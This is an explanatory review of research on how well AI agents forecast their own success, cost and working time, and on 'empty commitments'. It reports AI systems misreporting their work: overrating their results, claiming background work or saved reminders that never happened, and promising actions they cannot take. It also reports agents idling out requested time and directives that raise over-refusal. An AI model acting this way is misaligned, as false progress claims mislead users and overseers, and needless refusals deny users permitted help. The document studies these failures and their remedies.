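Asking the copies to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, by 13 to 15 points. In an ordinary review, the copies gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of being right, compared with 45% when they looked for bugs. One of the failed changes, to a library catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later piece of code would still leave the identifier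 out. Looking for bugs cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

A lower average is worth paying for only if the search finds real faults. For GPT it apparently didn't. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on changes that worked and by 12 on changes that didn't. Ordinary statistics can produce that kind of correction more cheaply. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which replaces a stated estimate s with

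1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are the numbers that best fit a record of earlier estimates and outcomes. This reduced GPT's average calibration gap from 42 points to 1, while looking for bugs reduced it only to 30.

However, as long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. GPT's estimates ranked tasks so poorly that a good correction must move most of them close to 35%, which does little to help the user choose which changes to check. The method also requires a record of results on similar tasks, which a user with an unusual job won't have.

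Gemini and Claude may have gained more from the search. It lowered Gemini's confidence by 18 points on failed changes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A larger drop on failed changes is the desired result, but with 100 tasks neither model's difference is statistically significant.

A second opinion from another company's model would not have solved the problem. Before the work, all three models made the same forecast about a task's success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own.

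### How much is left to spend

A working agent also has to judge whether the job still fits the budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models, at each turn, either to give a range for the budget they still needed or to declare the task impossible within the limit. A range can express uncertainty, unlike a single number, and an answer of "impossible" can serve as a warning.

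If an agent makes such estimates while it works, the estimates themselves use up tokens (the chunks of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work). To keep the two apart, Lin and colleagues recorded first and asked later:

1. The model did the whole task without a budget, and the researchers logged what it spent at each turn and whether it succeeded.
2. They replayed the record up to a given turn, added a summary of the spending so far, and asked the same model for its estimate. They repeated this for every turn except the last, although for the long coding runs they used a sample of turns.
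3. They compared each estimate with what the run went on to spend and how it ended.

Five models went through this procedure on four kinds of task: puzzles in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, questions that need several searches, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on time, storage and money.

For runs that succeeded, the score combines coverage (whether the range contained the true remaining cost R) with tightness (how narrow it was). A range from L to H that contains R scores

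1 − (H − L)/R

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses R scores zero, as does a verdict of "impossible". If a run has 10,000 tokens still to spend, a range of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6. A range of 5,000 to 15,000 scores nothing, because it is as wide as the cost itself, and 6,000 to 9,000 scores nothing because it misses.

On the coding tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time, and the other models' ranges contained it 30% of the time or less. These hit rates probably make the models look worse than they are, because the models were told to give the tightest range that would still cover the cost, but not how certain to be. The scoring can also favour a narrow range that often misses over a wide one that rarely does. A range 20% as wide as the true cost that contains it 40% of the time scores 0.32 on average, while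 one 80% as wide that contains it 95% of the time scores 0.19.

But an instruction to give tight ranges doesn't explain why most of the misses were in the same direction. For all five models and all four kinds of task, the ranges that missed the actual spending were more often too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

Success at the tasks was only weakly correlated with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35 across models and tasks. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at telling feasible runs from impossible ones, and GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the actual value most often. Estimates did not always improve as the work went on. Gemini's judgements of feasibility were much more accurate over a whole box puzzle than on the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's judgements on coding tasks got worse.

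### Alarms that come late

The models were slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when there is little computing left to save and a user with a deadline may have little time to find an alternative.

Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of acting on these late warnings by stopping each run at the model's first statement that it was impossible. Depending on the model, this would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

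These totals mix very different tasks, so the next table compares coding with the warehouse business. A false alarm is a verdict of "impossible" on a run that succeeded.

| Model | Coding: tokens saved on failed runs | Coding: false alarms | Warehouse: tokens saved on failed runs | Warehouse: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 19.5% | 0 | 90.9% | 176 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1% | 0 | 41.9% | 50 |
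| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 0 | 74.3% | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 0 | 70.5% | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 0 | 85.4% | 189 |

About 97% of the false alarms came from the warehouse test, where the rule also saved the most. This test is the least natural of the four. The business has no fixed goal beyond making money, so the researchers set a cash target and limits after recording each run, choosing them so that half of the runs would miss them. False alarms there may also be more frequent than the published rates of 4% to 15% suggest, because those rates appear to be calculated over all estimates, including those from failed runs, which can't produce a false alarm.

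The models did better on coding, which is probably more relevant to commitments. They never declared a successful run impossible at any of the sampled turns. However, they declared only 44 of the 125 failed runs impossible, although the sampling may have missed a few more such warnings. So a user has good reason to believe a coding agent that says a job is impossible, but can't assume the job will succeed if the agent gives no such warning. Lin and colleagues also found that training improves the yes-or-no judgement much more easily than the ranges.

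### Scoring finished work

An agent can misjudge what it has done even after the work is over, when it no longer has to predict what it will do next. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) examined this in preliminary experiments for *AgentTime*, a study of how agents handle time. The agents received a compiled program and its documentation and had to rebuild the program from scratch. Each result's score was the percentage of hidden tests it passed.

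Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to score their own work before they stopped. Both overrated it by about 20 points on average, and their scores were only weakly related to the real ones. They often gave themselves about 80 even when the real score was much lower. In a second experiment, the researchers waited until each run had ended, then sent a new message asking the model to score its work. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

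Opus 5's estimates may not be more cautious than the other models'. A model that gives itself about 85 for any serious attempt will overrate a program that scores 65 and underrate one that scores 97. Opus 5's programs averaged 96.8, so it had almost no room to overrate them. Its only reported failure, an attempt to rebuild the PHP programming language, is consistent with this explanation. Opus 5 and Sol both judged that their work on that task had gone badly, but still gave themselves about 70. The real scores were 7 and 14.5.

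### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in another

Sonnet's confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, while confidence fell for all three models in Kaddour and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own chances in the middle of its run. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to read the record of a run and consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which invites doubt. Their last estimate during the work came at 75% of the steps, when there was often no complete solution to assess, so the copy may have been judging the unfinished work instead of forecasting how it would end. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

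In both studies, though, confidence changed in much the same way on runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Average confidence can rise or fall for many reasons, including the wording of the question, so a drop is a useful warning only if it is larger on the runs that are going to fail.

One reason estimates don't improve sooner is that agents change their plans. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models with downloadable weights answer difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, then jumped to 0.85 at the final step. On one set of questions, agents abandoned their line of search in 87% of runs, 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little bearing on the final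 answer. In one run, an agent's confidence sank from 70% to 55% over four searches, but stopping it there would have been a mistake, because it then combined its clues differently, found the right person and finished at 95%.

Final confidence was much more informative here than in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews of finished code, where the AUROC was at most 0.58 unless the reviewer looked for bugs. This may be because a researcher who finds a person matching every clue has strong evidence of being right, while a change to a program can look correct and still fail a test that the reviewer can't run. Li and colleagues recommend using an agent's final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting the agent along the way. This is sensible for research questions, but it gives no early warning, and final confidence may not be informative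 enough for code.

Another reason is that much of the outcome depends on the task, which doesn't change as the work goes on. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly results cluster by task in large collections of recorded coding runs, where agents had attempted many tasks more than once. On a scale from 0 (the task makes no difference) to 1 (every attempt at a task ends the same way), it found values between 0.71 and 0.82. An agent that can recognise hard tasks could therefore make most of its forecast before it begins. To improve that forecast as it works, it has to judge whether this attempt is going better or worse than usual, which seems to be harder. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on the outcomes of its own runs. Even after this training, the agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more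 trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

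## Can an agent say how long a job will take?

An agent that recognises a hard job at the start, as Hathidara's did, still has to tell the user when it will finish. A language model lacks most of the information it needs to predict this. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model learns from its training data how long tasks take people, and its prompt may include the date and time. But it can't observe its own speed or how much time passes while it generates a reply. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't indicate which applies. Some providers also offer the same model at more than one speed.

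Many agents can run a command that reads the clock. They can use it to measure how long they have been working, but not to predict how long the rest of the job will take.

### Estimates for short tasks

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a poem or debugging a program, and timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models gave somewhat longer estimates for tasks that took longer. Two small models with downloadable weights, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually underestimated, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

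The models did much better when they only had to say which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. They were almost always right, but one task in such a pair often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then built harder pairs, including 11 in which the harder-sounding task finished sooner. For example, writing a cache (a store for recently used data) took 9.4 seconds, while an easier-sounding logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11, which suggests it was judging duration by difficulty. The evidence is thin, because the two tasks in some of these pairs differed by only a fraction of a second, and the other three models were right on five or six pairs. If all four models had guessed at random, there would have been about a one in eight chance that at least one did as badly as GPT-5.

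When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, the work took longer, which brought the actual time closer to GPT-5's overly long estimates. The estimates therefore looked more accurate, with the median ratio of estimated to actual time falling from 7.8 at the lowest setting to 3.8 at the highest.

### Forecasts for longer jobs

*AgentTime*, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, compares agents' forecasts of how long tasks will take with the time they actually spend. The researchers gathered 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to research projects that can occupy an agent for hours. They asked Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, how many minutes each task would take. Each agent did the task in a separate session, because it might have adjusted its work to fit a forecast made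 in the same one. The agents had no time limit, and a timer outside their environment recorded when they stopped.

The "typical miss" in the table is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of the factor by which each forecast was off. Forecasts of half the real time and twice the real time are both off by a factor of 2.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
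| Median working time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average forecast ÷ working time (geometric mean) | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Slope | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

An agent can miss because its forecasts are all too long by about the same factor, or because it gives much the same answer for short and long jobs. To separate these errors, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation

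log(forecast) = α + β · log(working time) + error

If the slope β is 1, a job that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, even if every forecast is three times too long. If β is 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the length of the job. With a slope of 0.89, a job ten times as long gets a forecast about 7.8 times as long, so all three agents could tell short jobs from long ones.

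Sol's larger error is mostly a consistent overestimate, which a developer could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. If Sol's errors are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the corrected forecasts would still typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. Fable and Astra have little consistent bias, and correcting it would leave each model's forecasts typically off by a factor of at least about 2.

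Some of this error is unavoidable, because an agent's working time varies when it repeats the same job. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software issues. Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. If working times vary about as much, even an agent that knew its average time for every job would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

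Time forecasts can also be accurate on average and still be useless. In the earlier program-rebuilding experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus's forecasts looked accurate because it happened to take 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, so nearly the same guess was about four times too long.

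The newer agents' slopes may look better partly because the 222 tasks differ so much. The descriptions make it clear that answering a multiple-choice question takes less time than replicating a research paper, but it's harder to tell which of two programs will take longer to rebuild. Garikaparthi's models were also good at ordering very different tasks but poor at ordering similar ones.

### Working for a set time

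Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, but it could follow a requested duration to within a factor of 1.18. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by telling the agents to work on each task for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking the clock as it works, but it gets no such feedback while making a forecast.

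Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long on the same task, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Most of this difference remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so it comes mainly from the models.

An agent that stops on time may have spent some of that time idle. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which Astra had finished an agentic task on time. In 11, it was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the period was over. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a science question, Fable had an answer after about 20 seconds, then kept reading the clock. An agent with nothing left to do might reasonably wait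 if a user has insisted on the full period, but it should tell the user that it is waiting. The longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

Agents also rely on the clock when they report how long they worked. When Sol could see the session record, its estimates of its own working time on 23 finished tasks were off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, the error grew to a factor of 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. An agent's report that a task took twenty minutes is therefore fairly reliable if its record contains timestamps and close to a guess otherwise.

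### People usually err the other way

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect their own project to go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, but those who finished during the study took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as possible. When other students thought aloud while making predictions, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the project and only 7% were about their past experience.

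The two studies measured different things, so agents that overestimate their working time aren't necessarily more prudent than these students. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) distinguish the work a job requires from the date somebody finishes it. In one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, the assignment took about an hour of work, but the students finished it six or seven days later. Much of their error must have been about when they would get round to it. The agents in *AgentTime* started at once and had no other commitments. An agent that has to wait for other jobs to finish, or for a sleeping laptop to wake, could be late in the same way as the students.

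### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents tend to overestimate the minutes a job will take but underestimate the tokens. Bai and colleagues let each of their eight models inspect the code before estimating how many tokens it would need to resolve the issue. All eight estimated too low, especially for input tokens, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Lin and colleagues collected budget ranges during the work, and the ranges that missed were also mostly too low.

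Part of the explanation may be that input tokens accumulate in a way that is easy to overlook. At every turn, the agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model. If each of n turns adds k tokens, the total input is

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2

If each of 40 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation is 80,000 tokens long, but the total input is 1.64 million because each turn sends the earlier text again. An agent that counted only the final conversation would underestimate its total input by a factor of about 20. The repeated text probably adds much less to the working time than to the token count, since providers can store the processed version and reuse it. Repeated input can't fully explain the underestimates, however, because the models also underestimated their output tokens, which the software bills only once as output.

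The overlong time estimates may come from the many examples in training data of how long tasks take people. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a skilled professional would need. Compared with the models' estimates for themselves, the answers were about four times longer for Fable 5 and three times longer for Sol. So the models do expect to be faster than people, but perhaps not by enough. On short tasks they expected no advantage, which would fit the large overestimates that Garikaparthi found. When a model estimates tokens, it has no equivalent human figure to start from.

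Both explanations are conjecture. The studies of time and tokens used different models and tasks, and no agent in them forecast both for the same job. Testing this would be informative, because the two forecasts together imply a speed. If an agent forecast twice the actual minutes and half the actual output tokens, the implied speed would be a quarter of its real speed, which a model can't observe.

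### What a promised deadline is worth

If each agent in *AgentTime* had promised to finish within its forecast time, Sol would have been late on at most 17% of tasks, Astra on 34% and Fable on 37%. Sol was the least accurate forecaster but would have kept the most promises, because it forecast about three times as long as it needed. Long estimates are safer for a user with a deadline, but they can mislead a user who is deciding whether to wait for the agent or do the job themselves.

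An agent counts as on time in these percentages if it stops by the deadline, even if its work is wrong. If an agent stops in time on 83% of jobs and gets 60% of jobs right, the user receives correct work on time in about half of cases, assuming that lateness and errors are unrelated. The share would be higher if most of the late jobs were also wrong.

An operator could replace the agent's guess with measured times. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking up estimates in that log, but did not test this. The essay *Planning Fallacy* similarly advises people to ask how long comparable projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about the current one.

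An agent can also use the log to choose how often its promises will fail. If the next job is like n earlier ones, the chance that it takes longer than all of them is 1/(n + 1). Suppose nine earlier jobs took 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 and 40 minutes. An agent that promises 40 minutes has a 10% chance of being late. If it promises the median, 11 minutes, it will be late about half the time.

It is hard to decide which jobs are alike. Human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide. Bai and colleagues found that 11% of the issues experts had expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average issue they had expected to take under 15 minutes. The log also has to record the model and its speed setting, because changing either can make old times misleading.

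Even a good log mainly corrects the average estimate. When Buehler and colleagues had students relate their past experience to a new assignment, the bias almost disappeared, with students predicting an average of 7.0 days and taking 7.0. But individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, about as much as those of students without this help.

Evidence from the current job can supply information that the log lacks. *TokenCast* (2026) uses the calls an agent has already made to forecast how many more tokens it will use. The forecast allows for later calls using more tokens as the conversation grows. An operator could forecast the remaining time in a similar way.

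An agent with a clock can also promise something that doesn't depend on a forecast, such as "I'll send you whatever I have at six." Astra could probably keep such a promise fairly often, since it overran by more than 5% in only about 13% of its runs, excluding the shortest request for each task. Something in its set-up would still have to keep it running until six.

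## Do AI systems promise things their set-up cannot do?

An AI system can estimate when it will finish a job that it isn't working on. In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, the site's senior AI editor describes asking ChatGPT to turn nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries, into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT recommended transcribing the tables itself over using Google's text recognition, and told him that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later he asked how much longer it needed, and it replied, "About 2–3 hours." The next day he still had no spreadsheet. ChatGPT told him only after he questioned it that it couldn't work on such a job after its reply ended.

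Some users report, anecdotally, that AI systems have promised them work the systems could not do. In *Prompting Assistants leads to more non-truths around capabilities*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an AI career adviser that offered to look for jobs while he collected his children from school. Three days later he had heard nothing. He asked how it would contact him, and it replied that he might get a notification. It stated that it couldn't search job listings only after he said he doubted that it was looking. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* describes a user who worked with ChatGPT on a book for more than two weeks and then asked how to download the 487-megabyte file, which did not exist.

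People write such reports when a chatbot has disappointed them, so the reports can't show how often this happens. They do show that asking a chatbot about its progress is a poor way to check whether it is working. ChatGPT told the TechRadar editor that his question about timing had paused the work, although no work was under way. In *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a user who had waited four weeks says that GPT-4o repeatedly assured them the work was real. A better test is to demand the result at once, as another user in that thread recommends.

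### What makes a promise empty

A promise presupposes that the speaker can keep it. Tang and colleagues take this condition from the philosopher John Searle and turn it into a test that software can apply. They call a commitment feasible if some sequence of actions available to the agent would fulfill it in time, and empty if none would. The result depends only on the agent's set-up when it replies, so an operator can identify an empty commitment before the deadline.

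A commitment can be empty because the agent has no tool for the act, because it won't be running at the time, or because a third party would have to act and the agent cannot commit them. Tang and colleagues separate these cases from two other failures. In a false completion claim, the agent reports that it did work when its own record shows it did not. An unanchored promise is feasible, but the agent doesn't make the tool call that would secure it.

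| Reply | Set-up and tool use | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll email you the summary tomorrow." | No email tool | Empty: no tool for the act |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | No scheduler | Empty: not running at the time |
| "A colleague will call you back today." | No way to pass cases to staff | Empty: cannot commit a third party |
| "Done! Reminder set for 9 am." | No tool call | False completion claim |
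| "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." | Scheduler available but not called | Unanchored promise |

The reminder appears twice because the same promise can fail in different ways. It would have been sound if the agent had called the scheduler before replying. The agent can keep the promise "Once you send the file, I'll review it" even without tools, because it runs again when the user writes.

An agent can avoid all of these failures by refusing every request, so Tang and colleagues also count over-refusal, which is declining a request the system could have fulfilled. For example, an agent with a scheduler over-refuses if it replies, "I can't set reminders."

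### The test

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests for something to happen later. They included 93 reminders and 50 requests of each of these kinds: watching for an event, arranging a call from staff, delivering a text at a later time, and remembering a fact for the next conversation. The researchers wrote templates for about half of them and adapted the rest from collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. Each model answered every request in five set-ups:

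- no tools;
- basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, which can't make anything happen later;
- the basic tools and a scheduler;
- the basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations;
- the basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff.

Each set-up came in two versions. In one, as in most real products, the instructions did not describe what the agent could do after its reply. The other added a few plain facts, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The researchers also gave the model two roles, a general assistant and a support agent for a fictional energy company. The results below are for the general assistant unless marked as covering both roles.

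An automatic checker graded the replies:

1. A language model listed every promise of later action in the reply, without seeing which set-up the agent had.
2. Fixed rules compared each promise with the set-up and with the tool calls the agent had made. A language model decided the few cases that the rules didn't cover.
3. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it declined the request or claimed to have completed an action.
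4. Software combined these answers into one label for the whole reply.

The rules tested only for the right kind of tool call, not its contents, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

### Small models and a frontier model

Four small models with downloadable weights (8 to 14 billion parameters) were tested with no tools and no information about their set-up. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of their replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. In another 41.2%, they honestly declined or explained how the user could get the result without them.

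The 45.9% failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Averaged over both roles, the models failed on 82% of requests to remember something but on only 19% of requests to watch for an event. Leaving out the memory requests would lower the average for both roles from 38% to about 29%. "I'll remember that" is a natural way to agree to such a request, and it is true until the conversation ends. The support agent failed less often than the general assistant, in 30.6% of replies, but 27.3% of its commitments were promises on behalf of other people, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

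OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and deferred honestly in 81.6%. It made no false completion claims in its 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. Tang and colleagues conclude that better models fail less often, based on a comparison of one frontier model with four small ones. Ministral 3 14B, the largest of the small models, failed more often than the other three, at 59.7%.

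GPT-6.1 Sol was also the checker's language model, so it graded its own replies. To measure the checker's errors, two people labelled 300 replies without seeing its verdicts. They agreed almost perfectly on the replies they both labelled. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. The replies it wrongly flagged were most often honest deferrals or clarifying questions that it classed as empty commitments.

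Allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more, and the best small model's at 24.3% or more. These bounds are the measured rates multiplied by the checker's overall precision, so they assume that the checker is as precise for agents without tools as it is on average. People labelled only the small models' replies, so the checker's accuracy on GPT-6.1 Sol is unknown. But GPT-6.1 Sol very probably fails less often than the best small model, because the checker would have to miss more than four-fifths of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures for their rates to be equal.

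Every request in this test invited a promise, but few requests did in ordinary use of early chatbots. Tang and colleagues also searched about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no tools in those conversations. The checker found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 cases they examined. Most of the others were promises inside a story or email that the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the model was about to do in the same reply. Correcting for these false positives gives a rate of about 0.39 per 1,000, or one reply in 2,500. The rate has probably risen since, because people now ask assistants more often to do things at a later time.

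### What a new tool changes

A tool makes only some promises feasible. When the small models had a scheduler, they failed in 14.8% of replies, and almost none of their empty commitments were about when the agent would be running. They still promised to send emails, which they had no tool for, and to remember things for the next conversation. The failure rate was 28.8% when they had memory instead of a scheduler, and 23.7% when they instead had a way to pass cases to staff.

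Models that have the right tool don't always use it. In the set-up with a scheduler, the small models made 7.6% of their feasible promises without the necessary call, excluding replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as the time of the reminder. With memory available, they falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4% of their replies. Llama 3.1 8B used the memory in 62.8% of its replies and made false completion claims in 2.0%. Each of the other three used it in under 20% and made such claims in 11% to 16%. The models often seem to make a false claim instead of calling the tool.

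GPT-6.1 Sol left 1.2% of its promises unanchored when it had a scheduler, and it never over-refused. But it called the scheduler in only 34.8% of its replies, compared with 54.8% for the small models, because it often asked for details first. The test ended after one reply, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol would have set the reminder once the user answered.

### Facts, directives and rewriting

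Tang and colleagues compared three remedies on the small models. The first was to state the facts about the set-up. The second was a set of directives that named the tool for each kind of later action and told the model never to promise anything it hadn't scheduled. In the third, the checker examined each finished reply. If it found a failure, the same model rewrote the reply to remove the promise or false claim and say plainly what it couldn't do.

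| | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give directives | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, an agent couldn't serve any of these requests, so the directives couldn't cause over-refusal here. They needed no extra software and worked almost as well as rewriting, except on requests to remember something. Over both roles, the models still failed on 28% of those requests, even though they had been told explicitly in the directives that they couldn't remember anything for a later conversation.

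The directives look much less worthwhile with a scheduler. The failure rate covers all 293 requests, while the over-refusal rate covers only the 193 or so that the scheduler can serve. For every 293 requests, the directives prevented about 13 failures and added about 17 needless refusals. They are worth using only if a failure harms the user at least 1.3 times as much as a needless refusal. A failed reminder to pay the rent probably does, because a user who gets a refusal can still set an alarm.

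Rewriting prevented about 37 failures for every 293 requests and added only one or two needless refusals. With memory instead of a scheduler, it raised over-refusal by 5 points. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, because the checker that chose which replies to rewrite also graded the new versions, so any failure it missed stayed in the reply and was not counted. The method is also expensive for an operator with a small model, because the checker ran GPT-6.1 Sol on every reply, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies when it answered the user itself. A cheaper checker might work, but Tang and colleagues did not test one.

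Rewriting makes a reply honest but no more useful, because it doesn't change the tool calls. If a user asks for a reminder and the agent promises one without making the tool call to set it, the user learns from the rewritten reply that there is no reminder, although the agent could have set one. Sending the reply back to the model with permission to make the missing call would serve the user better, but the experiment didn't include this.

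### Why the facts didn't help once there was a scheduler

When an agent has no tools, the facts almost determine the right reply. If it can't act after the conversation ends, it should say so. The small models deferred honestly in 63.8% of replies when their instructions included the facts, compared with 41.2% when they didn't.

When the model has a scheduler, the facts it is given include that it will run again whenever a scheduled task comes due. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is consistent with this, so the facts give the model no reason to withhold the promise. They also don't include an instruction to call the scheduler when making the promise, and a promise made without that call is unanchored. The share of unanchored promises rose from 7.6% to 14.0%, although an increase of this size could be chance.

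Although the failure rate did not change, failures fell on some types of request and rose on others. Across both roles, the facts reduced failures on memory requests, which a scheduler can't serve, from 62% to 50%. But failures rose slightly on reminders, event-watching and later deliveries, which it can serve. Some of the small models also became too cautious. Gemma 4 12B's over-refusal rate rose from 9.3% to 18.1%, possibly because the facts still listed several things it couldn't do, but Qwen3.5 9B's rate fell from 15.0% to 10.9%.

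### What developers tell their models about later work

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, counts "claiming to do work in the background when no work was occurring" as deception, alongside behaviours such as inventing citations and lying about what tools returned. OpenAI found deception of some kind in 1.6% of the production traffic it sampled for the reasoning version of the model, but doesn't say how much of it concerned background work. The category clearly covers a chatbot that falsely says it is working on a spreadsheet, but it may not cover a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow", which doesn't misdescribe anything the model has done so far.

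ChatGPT's instructions appear to address this problem. According to *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, an unofficial copy of them, the model cannot work in the background and must do the task in its current response. It must also never tell the user to wait or give a time estimate. Like the directives in the experiment, these instructions combine a fact with a rule. The "2–3 hours" that the TechRadar editor got would have broken the rule against time estimates, though his version of ChatGPT may not have had the same instructions.

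A rule this broad can mislead a model that has a scheduler. ChatGPT gained one in January 2025, and the programmer Willison (2025) used it to set a reminder and received it by email. From then on, ChatGPT could keep a promise to remind someone, as long as it called the scheduler. A model with both the rule and a scheduler will refuse requests for reminders it could set unless it recognises that scheduling a task for later is different from claiming to work on it in the background.

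A model should be able to tell users what its set-up can't do, even when its instructions are secret. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model may typically tell users about its capabilities and tools while keeping the text of its instructions private.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests that developers building their own products tell the model not to end its turn while it can still take an authorised next step, and to take that step instead of offering to. This instruction would have suited the spreadsheet job, which ChatGPT could have begun at once, but it doesn't help with a reminder for tomorrow. The guide also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which resembles GPT-6.1 Sol's habit of asking before setting a reminder.

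Developers can also give a model real background work. In OpenAI's background mode, the model works on a request while the developer's software checks repeatedly whether the result is ready. For GPT-6.2, a developer can choose a completion window of two or eight hours. A separate feature lets a model carry on while a slow tool runs, but according to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, the developer's application still has to run the tool and manage any background jobs.

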